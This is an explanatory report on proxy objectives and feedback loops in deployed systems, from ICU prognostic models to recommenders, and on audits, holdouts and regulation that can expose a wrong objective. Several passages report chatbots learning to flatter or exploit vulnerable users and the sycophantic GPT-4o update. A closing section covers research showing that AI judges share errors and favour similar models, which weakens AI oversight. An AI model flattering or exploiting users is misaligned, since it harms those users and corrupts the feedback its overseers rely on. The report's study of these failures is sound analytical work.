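In medicine, a self-fulfilling prediction can lead to deaths. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital with a scarce machine that adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital offers it only to patients with at least a 10 per cent chance of survival. A model trained on records from 2015 to 2020 predicts a 9 per cent chance for a patient with failing lungs who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the hospital refuses the machine and the patient dies.

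Other patients like this one die too. The old model predicted that 9 in 100 would survive, but none did. Retraining the model on the hospital's records from 2020 to 2025 corrects this small error by lowering their predicted chance of survival to zero. If better machines could now save 20 in 100 of these patients, the hospital would never learn this from its records.

A model's accuracy can even rise because of the harm it does, as van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*. In their example, a hospital gives radiotherapy to all its end-stage cancer patients and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then stops treating patients with a poor forecast. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, so they lose the treatment,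 even though their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

Suppose 40 in 100 patients with fast-growing tumours survive six months with radiotherapy and 20 in 100 without it, while 60 in 100 patients with slow-growing tumours survive either way. If there are 100 patients of each kind, the new policy causes 20 extra deaths. Researchers often measure accuracy by how often a model gives a random survivor a better forecast than a random patient who died, counting ties as half. The model's score rises from 0.60 to 0.71 because the policy widens the gap between the two groups' survival rates.

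Higher accuracy after deployment can also be a good sign. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work out what it means in a simple setting where the model uses one yes-or-no feature and doctors previously treated either everyone or no one.

| Whom doctors treat once they use the model | Doctors previously treated everyone | Doctors previously treated no one |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a good forecast | Higher accuracy means harm | Higher accuracy means benefit |
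| Patients with a bad forecast | Higher accuracy means benefit | Higher accuracy means harm |

Balcarcel and colleagues give an example of a useful model that becomes less accurate. It predicts a dangerous drop in a patient's blood pressure, doctors give fluids and drugs, and the drop never comes. In the records, the prediction looks like a false alarm. A hospital that keeps whichever models stay accurate could therefore keep the radiotherapy model and abandon this one.

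A calibration check, which compares forecast rates with actual ones, would detect the change in the radiotherapy example, because the model forecasts 40 survivors in 100 and only 20 survive. But researchers check calibration much less often, and a mismatch does not show whether the model has helped or harmed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment has been useless for treatment decisions, because either it changed nobody's treatment or the changes made no difference. In an earlier version of the paper, they noted that American and European regulators' plans for monitoring medical software also centred mostly on predictive performance.

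The hospitals in these papers are invented. Van Amsterdam and colleagues' simulations suggest that the harmful cases can arise without extreme assumptions about how well treatments work, but neither team measured how often such cases occur in practice.

### Outcomes that nobody observes

The hospital in the radiotherapy example could discover its mistake by comparing its results with those of a neighbouring hospital that still treated everyone. If every hospital uses the same system, there is no such neighbour. Theory can leave out this comparison too. *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* (2024) points out that the framework of Perdomo and colleagues has no case in which the system is not in use, so the framework can't be used to define the effect of introducing a system.

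A single organisation can also lose its basis for comparison when it sees outcomes only for the people its system selected. For example, an employer might use a test to hire 100 of 1,000 applicants and find that 80 of them do well. If 80 per cent of all the applicants would have done well, hiring at random would have worked about as well, but the employer can't tell because it never sees the other 900 at work. If it then trains the next test on its current staff, as pymetrics did for its clients, that test will favour people who resemble those the last one selected.

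The best evidence about missing outcomes comes from predictions that doctors make without software. Many people remain in a coma after doctors restart their hearts. Doctors often withdraw life support because they expect a poor outcome, and the patient then dies, as predicted. Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, studied 2,391 such patients treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. For 1,431 of them, nobody could know what full treatment would have achieved. Some had died after doctors withdrew life support. Others had died from organ failure or another cardiac arrest, when doctors might already have held back some treatments.

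The researchers recruited 38 experts, and groups of three or four reviewed each of these cases. Each expert estimated the patient's chance of waking up and leaving hospital alive if life support had continued.

| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert put it this high | All the experts put it this high |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 63.8% of patients | 15.9% of patients |
| 5% or more | 31.0% | 4.9% |
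| 10% or more | 14.2% | 1.3% |

Most of these patients would probably have died anyway, since the median estimate was below 1 per cent. The estimates are also opinions from people who knew the patient had died. But the table shows that experts often disagree about deaths that most studies count as certain. A model trained on such records would learn doctors' past decisions along with the effects of the illness.

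Some pessimistic predictions hold up in a fairer test, on patients whose life support is not withdrawn early. Goetze, Rémi and colleagues (2026), in *Neuroprognostication after cardiac arrest in patients without withdrawal of life-sustaining therapy*, followed 101 patients at eight German hospitals who were still in a coma after three days. Their doctors did not withdraw life support during the first four weeks. A year later, 33 had a good outcome. Single warning signs were sometimes wrong. For example, 5 of the 29 tested patients who later did well lacked normal eye reflexes in the first week. But nobody with two or more warning signs within 14 days had a good outcome.

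That study had to leave out patients whose doctors withdrew life support early. These patients' test results resembled those of the patients who did badly, so Goetze and colleagues think self-fulfilling predictions are unlikely to be the main explanation, although they cannot rule them out.

Even a correct prediction can prevent people from learning whether it was correct. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* distinguishes predictions that change an outcome from those that change only how it comes about. If doctors stop treating a patient because they predict death, and the patient would have died anyway, the outcome is the same, but they cannot use the death as evidence that they were right. An organisation can preserve some evidence by randomly choosing a holdout group to keep off its system, which is easiest to arrange before everybody depends on it.

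### People who adapt to the measure

Systems can also change the people whose reactions are used to judge them. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulate a user whose original taste is a single number, 0.2. A recommender shows the user 100 items, each also a number, and after each one the user asks for something higher or lower. The user's current taste is a weighted average of the original taste and everything shown so far. The recommender scores points for showing items close to the current taste.

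The designer tests 100,000 versions that differ in how far they move after each answer, but underestimates how easily the user's taste shifts. The test gives the original taste the weight of 50 items, when its real weight is five. After 100 items, the original taste therefore makes up a third of the current taste in the test but less than 5 per cent in the real user.

Across the versions, the correlation between test scores and real scores is 0.8. Yet the version with the best test score, 61,099, scores only 986 with the real user, while the best available version would have scored 56,539. El-Mhamdi and Hoang do not consider this compelling evidence about real recommenders. The simulation also omits a problem with the real score, which depends on the user's current taste. A recommender could move that taste far from 0.2 without losing points, as long as its items kept up with the change.

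In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, people who had used the ranked feed kept following the activists it had led them to, even after they turned the feed off. A company that looks only at its current records could easily mistake this effect of its ranking for a preference those people had always had.

People can also adopt a measure as their own aim, which the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen calls value capture. Someone who starts counting steps to get healthier may end up caring about the count, and a scientist may come to care more about citations than about the research. Neth agrees with Nguyen that metrics distort people's values but finds it less clear that they are bad overall, because a simple metric lets people make decisions when the things they care about are too complicated to measure.

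Value capture contributes to entrenchment by removing complaints. A pupil who wants to understand fractions may object when the tutoring program gives away the answer, but one who wants a high exercise count will be grateful, and so may a parent who is proud of the count. If the ministry surveys them, their satisfaction will count in favour of the program. Asking people whether they are getting what they want can reveal an inaccurate forecast, but it can't reveal this problem.

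Nguyen's idea fits many people's experience, but a philosophical account cannot show how common value capture is or how long it lasts. Value capture can also be harmless. For example, a person who becomes attached to a step count may simply walk more.

### Beliefs that circulate

Chatbots and people learn from each other. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) model what happens when neither side allows for this in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*. One AI adviser and N − 1 users try to estimate the same unknown quantity, and each takes a new, imprecise measurement at every step. The users never talk to each other, but they tell the adviser their estimates and how confident they are. The adviser combines these reports with its own measurements and broadcasts the result to the users, who combine it with their own measurements.

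To reflect how much they trust each other, the adviser multiplies each user's stated confidence by λ₁ (lambda one), and each user multiplies the adviser's by λ₂. A value of 1 means trusting the other party's estimate as much as one's own, and 0.1 means giving it a tenth of the weight implied by its stated confidence.

The problem arises because users double count evidence. Each user treats the adviser's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes what that user reported earlier. Each round trip from the adviser to all the users and back multiplies the weight of that evidence by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. If this factor is above 1, the weight of old evidence grows exponentially while new measurements arrive at a steady rate, so early errors outweigh everything the group learns later. Qiu and colleagues prove that the group has no chance of settling on the truth when the factor is above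 1, and is certain to settle on it eventually when the factor is at or below 1.

With N = 101, the adviser has 100 users. The group passes the threshold if both trust values are above 0.1, because 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1. If both are 0.12, each round trip multiplies the weight of old evidence by 1.44, and ten trips multiply it by 38. If both are 0.08, ten trips reduce it to about 1 per cent of its original value.

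A chatbot with millions of users is not necessarily far above the threshold, because, as Qiu and colleagues point out, people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows. If λ₁ is inversely proportional to the number of users, as it would be if the adviser averaged their reports instead of adding them up, group size no longer matters. People can also check facts, and AI systems can gain abilities from sources other than human opinion. The researchers leave open how strongly these factors counteract lock-in.

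They also ran a simulation in which a small language model, GPT-4.1-Nano, played 100 people and the authority they consulted. The simulated people started with opinions on one of four topics from a Reddit debating forum, such as whether population decline will benefit future generations. In each round, the authority read everyone's opinion and broadcast a summary, and people revised their views according to a set level of trust. Some opinions became more moderate, but on all four topics the group ended near one extreme, at about 0.1 or 0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1. The people received no new evidence, and the model's own leanings may explain some of the agreement.

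Data from real users is mixed. Qiu and colleagues measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were in WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They concentrated on morality, politics and religion, where variety fell over time in messages to GPT-4 but rose in messages to GPT-3.5. Across all subjects, variety fell for both models.

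They also looked at three dates when the site switched to a newer version of a model, and on their main measure the trend in variety turned downwards each time. Among the most active 1 per cent of users, version changes were associated with less variety in all six analyses, but only two results were statistically significant. The researchers are not certain why variety dropped and call the evidence preliminary. They suggest that variety may have risen in some cases because people found more uses for the chatbot. Messages are also weak evidence of beliefs, since someone who starts asking about spreadsheets may still be thinking about ethics.

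Only part of this applies to objectives. A company can change a chatbot's objective in a day, however firmly users hold their beliefs, and users can share a false belief even if the objective is sound. The two are most closely connected when the shared belief is about what makes a good answer. If people get used to long, flattering answers and start to rate them highly, their ratings will seem to confirm that the company chose the right objective. Qiu and colleagues did not test this, so their work gives a reason to look for it but little evidence that it happens.

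### Organisations that depend on the measure

A measure can also persist after everybody has seen its faults. Suppose the education ministry pays the tutoring company 1 cent for each completed exercise. With a million pupils doing 80 exercises a week for 40 weeks, the company earns 32 million dollars a year. If it removed the giveaway hints and pupils went back to 30 exercises a week, it would earn 12 million. The ministry may also have set a national target for completed exercises, and teachers may have learned to plan lessons around the weekly figures. Changing the measure would also make it harder to compare this year's results with last year's.

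Real organisations have become dependent in similar ways. The Australian government counted on Robodebt's savings, the Society of Actuaries judged health risk scores by how well they predicted cost, and Facebook's chief executive would not launch a correction that materially lowered the company's engagement measure.

Dependence may also discourage criticism. El-Mhamdi and Hoang write that, while one of them worked at Google, their paper on Goodhart's law stalled because it named YouTube among the platforms that optimise engagement. They say some of the main reviewers at Google would have accepted the passage if it had named only other platforms. This is one side's account of a single dispute.

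None of these cases shows how much difference the institutions made by themselves. A simulation of a freight market comes closer, although it concerns crowding rather than a proxy goal. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 AI agents choose among 20 haulage companies every day for 30 days. The agents ran on commercial language models, and their choices were already similar on the first day, when the three most popular companies received 79 per cent of first choices on average.

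This agreement did not last, because each company had limited capacity and raised its prices when it had to turn customers away. The top three companies' share settled at about 42 per cent; it would have been 18 per cent if agents had chosen at random. In one run, the first day's favourite fell from 74 per cent of first choices to about 12 per cent. The correction left agents facing higher prices, with the average rising from 0.53 to 0.96 on the simulation's scale.

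Ezaki and colleagues conclude that the persistence of the early agreement was "a property of the institutions, not of the model population". When they made prices rise more slowly, the favourite took longer to lose its lead but ended with a similar share. When they let agents see each company's remaining capacity, the top three's final share fell to 29 per cent. Using models from three different suppliers had no clear effect. But under the same rules, the top three kept more than 60 per cent of some simulated markets. All the agents had nearly identical instructions, so the initial crowding was probably close to a worst case.

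The favourite lost its position because depending on it began to hurt the agents themselves. Proxies seldom have this built-in limit. Any number of schools can use the exercise count without using it up, and most of the harm falls on the pupils, perhaps years later, while the company's income rises immediately.

### Why some reversals are fast

OpenAI began withdrawing its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days. Users could see the fault, the previous version still existed, and one company could make the decision. People had had little time to adapt to the new behaviour or build anything around it. But the remedies OpenAI promised added tests and other signals while keeping the underlying proxy, people's approval. The case shows that undoing a recent bad change is easier than giving up a measure a company has relied on for years.

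Facebook acted faster when its engagement weights harmed another metric it cared about. When the weights reduced daily use in India, Facebook planned changes for several countries within months, but its correction for health and civic topics came more than two years after it announced the new ranking.

A system can be slow to change even when its fault is visible. Robodebt's victims could see that their debts were wrong, but they had no power over the calculation, and the scheme ran for four years.

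Hidden faults are harder still to correct. If the GPT-4o update had flattered only the 2 per cent of users who were easiest to exploit, as the chatbots in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to do, most people would have noticed nothing. OpenAI could still have restored the old version, but would have had no obvious reason to.

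## Which tests can reveal that the objective is wrong?

Organisations usually test a system by checking how well it achieves its objective, so a system with the wrong objective can pass easily. The health-cost software predicted costs accurately for Black and White patients alike, and OpenAI's A/B test of the sycophantic GPT-4o update measured the same kind of approval that the model had been trained to increase. A larger sample or a stricter pass mark would not have exposed either fault. Exposing such faults takes evidence that the system was not optimised for, such as another measure of the goal, the outcomes of people who did not use the system, or the judgement of someone who knows the system's purpose.

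### Comparing scores with a second measure

An auditor can check a system's scores against a separate measure of the goal, as the health-cost audit did. Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues (2021) explain how in *Algorithmic Bias Playbook*, drawing on their work with hospitals, insurers and regulators. The auditor writes down what the system should predict and what it actually predicts, then compares the groups' averages on that separate measure at each level of score.

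Brookings' *To stop algorithmic bias, we first have to define it* points out that an auditor needs only the system's scores and some data on the real outcome. The auditor does not need to know how the system works, so a company can be audited without giving up its trade secrets.

Finding a good second measure takes more work. One American medical centre checked how its emergency department decided whom to assess first. The standard method combines a nurse's judgement with a forecast of the resources a patient will use, and that use can depend on race and insurance as well as illness. Emergency doctors and nurses listed the conditions they would not want to miss, and a team translated the list into diagnoses, laboratory tests and outcomes in the hospital's records. By this measure, the standard method was much better at catching critical conditions in White patients than in Black patients.

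The second measure may share the proxy's bias. In the earlier example, members of group B had to be 43 per cent sicker than members of group A to reach the insurer's 10,000-dollar cutoff. The table shows what an auditor would find if the second measure also missed some of B's illness but none of A's.

| Share of B's illness that the second measure records | B's apparent need at a score of 10,000 dollars | Apparent gap between B and A |
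|---|---|---|
| 100% | 14,300 | 43% |
| 85% | 12,100 | 21% |
| 70% | 10,000 | None |

In the last row, the system passes the audit although it has not improved. Obermeyer and colleagues therefore recommend using several measures. Even blood pressure is an imperfect measure, because clinics record it only for people who visit. An insurer could avoid this problem by sending nurses to examine a small random sample of its members at home.

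Comparing groups also cannot reveal harm that falls on everyone equally. If the tutoring program makes every pupil learn a tenth less, pupils with the same exercise count will still understand equally well, whichever group they are in.

### Checklists and the AEquity method

A checklist can raise doubts about an objective before anyone collects new data. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* (Wang, Landers and colleagues, 2022) lists questions about six sources of bias, starting with whether the prediction target is an appropriate proxy for patients' outcomes or needs. The researchers applied it to four models that predict which patients will return to hospital within 30 days. The target was a concern in all four because returns to hospital, like medical spending, reflect the care patients use rather than the care they need. The researchers also found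 no studies comparing the models' performance for Black and White patients.

A checklist takes little effort, but it raises suspicions without measuring anything, and the answers depend on what the organisation wants. For example, readmissions are a poor target for a hospital that wants to find its sickest patients, but a much better one for a hospital that wants to avoid the expense of readmissions.

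*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* (Gulamali, Sawant and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test called AEquity. It uses an autoencoder, a model that learns to compress data and then reconstruct it. The researchers train the autoencoder on samples of different sizes from one group and measure how quickly its errors shrink, which lets them estimate how much data a model needs to learn what that group's patients are like. If a label such as "high cost" picks out similar patients in two groups, the estimates for those groups should be similar too.

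The researchers tested three labels on the insurance records of 1,024 patients, about 3 per cent of the data available, with equal numbers of Black and White patients. When they used total cost to identify high-risk patients, the two groups' estimates differed by 0.47 on a logarithmic scale, so one group needed about 1.4 times as much data as the other. With active chronic conditions as the label, the difference was not statistically significant. The AEquity results therefore supported the same label as the original audit, using far fewer records. Among low-risk patients, a smaller difference remained even when the label was active chronic conditions.

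However, a label can pick out similar patients in both groups and still be useless. A label assigned by tossing a coin would pass AEquity's test if the groups were otherwise alike. AEquity also compares only the labels that somebody supplies. In a national health survey, AEquity measured the smallest difference between Black and White participants when the label was death within five years rather than a shorter period, but five-year mortality could still be the wrong target for a hospital trying to prevent deaths next month.

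The researchers also used AEquity to decide which patients' chest X-rays to collect, which addresses unrepresentative data rather than a wrong objective. This narrowed the gap in accuracy between Black and White patients by 29 to 96.5 per cent, depending on the diagnosis. For one diagnosis, lung consolidation, the gap narrowed while accuracy fell for both groups. The researchers did not test the X-ray labels because they had no better labels to compare them with. If AEquity shows that a label is distorted, somebody still has to find a better one, which Gulamali and colleagues acknowledge can be slow and costly.

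### Holdout groups

A holdout group, chosen at random to stay off the system or on its old version, can reveal harm that affects everyone else. If the two groups' outcomes differ by more than chance would explain, the system must be the cause.

Holdouts last longer than ordinary A/B tests and measure the combined effect of many changes. Suppose the tutoring company makes 20 changes, each of which lowers exam marks by 0.1 points. It tests each one by comparing 20,000 pupils who have the change with 20,000 who do not. If marks have a standard deviation of 15 points, each comparison has a standard error (the typical size of a chance difference) of 0.15 points, so no single test would reveal the harm. Together, the changes lower marks by 2 points. A holdout of 10,000 pupils who received none of the changes would show this clearly, because its standard error is also about 0.15 points.

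Spotify's *What is a Holdout Group?* reports that the company's holdouts have revealed cases where changes that each tested well had a negative effect together. It also explains how separate tests can exaggerate progress. Two changes may capture the same improvement, or one may improve a measure that another has made worse, so that both look like successes.

A holdout has to be large enough to detect the harm in question. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, the company holds out 1 per cent of them, and the chatbot raises the share of people who suffer some harm from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent. The standard error of the difference between the 100,000 people held out and the 9.9 million others is

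√(0.02 × 0.98 ÷ 100,000 + 0.022 × 0.978 ÷ 9,900,000) ≈ 0.00045,

or 0.045 percentage points. The rise of 0.2 points is about 4.5 standard errors, which would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times. Now suppose that the same rise occurs within a group that makes up 1 per cent of users.

| Comparison | People held out | Standard error (percentage points) | Size of the rise in standard errors |
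|---|---|---|---|
| All users, 1% held out | 100,000 | 0.045 | 4.5 |
| Small group, 1% held out | 1,000 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Small group, 10% held out | 10,000 | 0.15 | 1.3 |
| Small group, half held out | 50,000 | 0.09 | 2.2 |

With 1,000 people held out, the company could not distinguish the rise in harm from chance. Holding out half the group would give only moderate evidence. Harm in the group would have to rise to about 2.9 per cent before the 1,000-person holdout showed a difference of two standard errors.

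Severe harm to a small group is easier to find if an analyst checks that group separately. An overall rise from 2.0 to 2.2 per cent could also mean that harm rose from 2 to 12 per cent among one user in 50 and did not change for anyone else. Within that group, the rise would be about 31 standard errors. An analyst who checked 1,000 groups at the 5 per cent significance level would get about 50 false alarms, but could remove nearly all of them by ignoring differences of less than four standard errors. However, the analyst has to be able to identify the group, and in Williams and colleagues' simulations, the users who were easiest to exploit did not belong to any category that a company would normally record.

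The company also has to measure the goal the same way in both groups. Pupils who do not use the tutoring program have no exercise count, but they can sit the same exam as everyone else. If the holdout group uses an older version with the same objective, the comparison measures only the effect of changes made since then and misses any harm that both versions do.

The system can also affect people in a holdout through other people. For example, users with a chronological feed still read posts written for the ranked one. Holding out whole schools, towns or countries reduces this problem but makes the estimate less precise. If schools' average marks have a standard deviation of 5 points, holding out 50 schools of 200 pupils gives a standard error of about 0.7 points, compared with 0.15 for 10,000 pupils chosen individually.

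### What a holdout costs, and who bears the cost

If the system is good, holding people out of it can be unfair to them. Spotify notes that most teams therefore keep the holdout group small, limit how long it lasts and replace its members periodically. These precautions weaken the test. For example, a holdout whose members change every six months cannot reveal harm that takes two years to appear.

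The objection is weaker when nobody knows whether the system helps, since the people held out may be better off. It is also weaker when there are too few places for everybody. If a care programme has 1,000 places and 2,000 patients with about equal need, a lottery is a reasonable way to choose, and the patients who miss out form a comparison group without extra harm to anyone. The objection is strongest when a system is already known to prevent serious harm, and an organisation should then look for other evidence. In any holdout, the organisation can set in advance a level of harm at which it will end the comparison.

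The financial cost is often modest. The tutoring company in the earlier example earns 32 dollars a year from each pupil, so it would lose at most 320,000 dollars a year, or 1 per cent of its income, by holding out 10,000 of its million pupils. It would also have to maintain an old version of the program or arrange other lessons. A greater obstacle may be that the company would be paying for evidence that could end a profitable practice.

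### Early measures of late outcomes

Even a well-designed holdout can give the wrong answer if it ends too early. The ministry may care whether pupils can use mathematics at 18, but the company cannot wait that long before every decision. Medical researchers often face the same problem and use a surrogate outcome, an early measure that stands in for a later one, such as blood pressure in place of strokes.

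A surrogate is a proxy, and it can mislead even when it predicts the final outcome well. In the surrogate paradox, a treatment makes the final outcome worse even though it improves the surrogate and people with a better surrogate tend to have a better final outcome. Suppose the tutoring company randomly gives the giveaway hints to half its pupils and follows everyone until an exam two years later.

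| Pupils | Exercises a week | Exam mark |
|---|---|---|
| No hints, less active half | 20 | 48 |
| No hints, more active half | 40 | 52 |
| Hints, less active half | 70 | 43 |
| Hints, more active half | 90 | 47 |

With or without hints, pupils who do 20 more exercises a week score 4 marks higher. An analyst who had data only on pupils without hints would expect 50 extra exercises to add 10 marks. Instead, the hints lower the average mark from 50 to 45, because pupils think less about each exercise. A paradox can also arise if the early measure has no effect of its own. Keen pupils may both finish more exercises and do well in exams. If so, pushing other pupils to finish more will not help them.

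The best-known medical example is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial. After a heart attack, people with certain irregular heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and doctors had been prescribing drugs that suppressed these heartbeats. The trial gave two of the drugs only to patients whose irregular heartbeats they had been shown to suppress. By 1991, 63 of the 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on a placebo.

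Combining several early measures can reduce the risk. The economists Susan Athey, Raj Chetty, Guido Imbens and Hyunseung Kang call one such combination a surrogate index. Analysts use older data to learn how early measures predict the late outcome. In a new experiment, they use those measures to predict each participant's late outcome, then compare the average prediction for people who received the change with the average for those who did not. The economists tested this method on a Californian job-training experiment and found that employment in the first 18 months would have given a good estimate of the effect over nine years.

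The method relies on two strong assumptions. The early measures must together capture every way the change affects the late outcome, and they must predict that outcome as well in the new experiment as in the old data. The tutoring hints break both assumptions if the company measures only exercises and time spent. Adding a short test without hints a month later would help by detecting some of the loss in understanding.

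Past experiments provide a better check than data on past users. If a company has 30 old experiments with long-term results, it can check whether the changes that improved the early measure most also improved the late outcome most. This tests the effect of deliberately raising the early measure, which a correlation across users cannot show. The company still has to follow some new experiments until the late outcome is known, because a surrogate index that becomes an objective is subject to Goodhart's law like any other measure, and engineers may find changes unlike any in the old data.

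### What people notice

A staged release gives users time to report problems that no metric captures because nobody thought to measure them. The company gives a new version to perhaps 1 per cent of users, waits, and then extends it to more. If a product has 10 million users and 1 in 1,000 of those with the new version reports a particular fault, the first stage produces 100 reports while 9.9 million people still have the old version. This works best for faults that are quick and visible, and is less useful for harms that build up slowly or appear only at full scale. For instance, publishers had little reason to tailor their writing to Facebook's new ranking weights until those weights determined what most of their audience saw.

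Complaints can reveal a fault that no survey covered, as when BuzzFeed told Facebook that divisive posts were doing best. But people complain only if they notice a harm, know whom to tell and think it worth the trouble. People who enjoy flattery rarely report it, and Robodebt's letters left out the compliance team's telephone number. A small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that a system works, especially for groups who have trouble being heard.

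Appeals prompt a second look at individual cases, but the people who appeal are not typical. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions, 200 people appeal and reviewers overturn 80 decisions. The agency may conclude that errors are rare, because it has found them in only 0.8 per cent of its decisions. If reviewers then check a random sample of 500 of the other 9,800 decisions and find 50 wrong, those 9,800 probably include about 980 errors. The reviewers also have to judge each case by the goal. An officer who checked only whether the Robodebt system had divided a yearly income correctly would have upheld almost every debt.

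Experts can notice that something is wrong before they can say what it is, as OpenAI's testers did before the sycophantic update, but they are much worse at judging how often it happens. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals used to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers then checked it against 38,455 hospital stays and found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88 per cent of its alerts were false. Doctors had not recognised how poor it was, partly because they see alerts one patient at a time. They may well become annoyed by false alarms, but they get no alert when the model misses a case.

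This suggests that doctors, teachers and users are well placed to say what kind of fault to look for, and that an audit or holdout can then measure it. An organisation that dismisses their unease because its metrics look good will never measure the fault.

### Asking other AI models to review the system

People can read only a tiny share of what a large system produces. An AI model could read every conversation, including the 2 per cent in which a chatbot exploits a vulnerable user. Companies already use AI judges to compare answers and supply training data. But an AI reviewer may make the same mistakes as the system it reviews.

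*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how much more often models give the same answers than their accuracy would predict. Among 130 models, the mistakes of the more capable ones were more alike, even when the models came from different developers. Question difficulty did not seem to be the main reason.

Goel and colleagues also found that AI judges favoured models similar to themselves. One judge from the Qwen family marked 71 per cent of a small Qwen model's answers as correct, and 67 per cent of a larger Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, the Qwen model scored 41 per cent and the Llama model 51. All nine judges tested still favoured similar models after the researchers allowed for accuracy. They caution that this is a correlation, and that they measured similarity only on multiple-choice questions.

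*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time when both were wrong. Random guessing among the three wrong options would give 33 per cent. More accurate models again agreed more on their mistakes. Some of this agreement may arise because certain wrong answers look plausible, rather than because the models are similar, a problem Jo and colleagues identified in measurements of monoculture. The cause makes little difference to a company that relies on AI reviewers, since a reviewer that makes the same mistake will approve the wrong answer.

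#### How many opinions does a panel provide?

A panel of models is less likely to catch what one reviewer misses if the models tend to make the same mistakes. Under a standard formula, a panel of n reviewers whose errors have an average correlation of r provides as much information as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent reviewers. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to about 2.2 independent reviewers. All nine gave the same answer on 319 questions, and 9.1 per cent of those answers were wrong, compared with about 0.02 per cent if the models had been independent.

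Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike. Kohli estimated that human panels were about twice as independent, but the comparison favours people because the "correct" answer to each question was the one most of 100 human annotators had given. On ambiguous questions, a model could be marked wrong for a defensible reading.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models as judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers, and the table gives results for 400 pairs with a known preferred answer. The open models, whose weights anyone can download, were small. The frontier models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google.

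| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Correlation of errors | Equivalent number of independent judges | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Six frontier models | 89% | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0% |
| Six frontier and five open models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |

Using models from several companies did not help much, because frontier models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same one. Adding weaker models doubled the independent evidence, but the mixed panel was not the most accurate on this test, since three very good judges that share their few mistakes can still beat a more varied panel. On a second set of pairs, about safety, the frontier models were much less accurate and the mixed panel did best, with 71.3 per cent against 68.0 for the panel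 of GPT, Claude and Grok.

Some of the frontier models' shared errors may be mistakes in the reference answers. A judge with 92 per cent accuracy disagrees with the reference answer 8 times in 100. If 3 of those 100 reference answers are wrong, good judges will all reject them, and the researchers will record three shared mistakes. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) checked for this in a different task, rough numerical estimates by 15 small models. The models tended to miss in the same direction on the same questions, and removing the 5.5 per cent of questions with doubtful answers changed the average error very little. Faulty reference answers are therefore an unlikely explanation for the small models' shared errors, but they could still explain some of those made by much more accurate models.

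#### When agreement is good evidence

Agreement between models is more reliable in some subjects. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had models from different companies solve each problem separately, then picked the most common answer. On 30 questions from a 2024 mathematics competition, this selected the right answer from a pool of 12 candidates, all produced by one model, 57 per cent of the time. Taking the pool's most common answer succeeded 37 per cent of the time, and letting the model grade its own candidates succeeded 30 per cent of the time. No method could have beaten 57 per cent, because the pool contained no right answer to the other questions.

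The models never all gave the same wrong answer to any of the competition mathematics questions, but they did on 3 per cent of questions in a graduate science test and 14 per cent in a broad test with ten options per question. A mathematics problem has countless wrong answers, so models that get it wrong usually give different answers. A judge choosing the better of two answers can be wrong in only one way, so two mistaken judges always agree. Deciding whether a chatbot's advice served someone well is usually closer to choosing between two answers than to solving a mathematics problem.

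Some methods therefore treat agreement as a reason to check further. *JuryProbe* (2026) looks for cases where a panel of AI judges is likely to approve the same false claim, and checks those approvals against outside evidence. Hossain and colleagues recommend first testing a panel on a small set of trusted examples to find which mistakes its members share.

Like the measurements of monoculture, these studies score models against recorded answers, so they cannot detect a proxy that the models share. If several companies train their models on people's approval, a whole panel of those models may prefer the flattering answer because they all learned the same proxy. Trusted examples could reveal this only if people chose them by what happened after the advice, such as whether two friends made up, rather than by which answer readers liked.

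## Who can require those tests and force a change?

A company that tests its own system can keep bad results to itself, or go on using the system despite them. An outside body can prevent this only if it examines the objective, sees the data it needs and can force a change. Few regulators, courts or auditors meet all three conditions.

### What the Digital Services Act requires

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) has applied in full since February 2024. Its strictest duties fall on online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess the "systemic risks" that their services create, including through recommender systems, and take effective measures to reduce them. *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA* (Isola, 2026) explains that the law does not define systemic risk but lists four categories, one of which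 covers public health, minors and users' physical and mental well-being. Regulators can use this category to question what a feed optimises.

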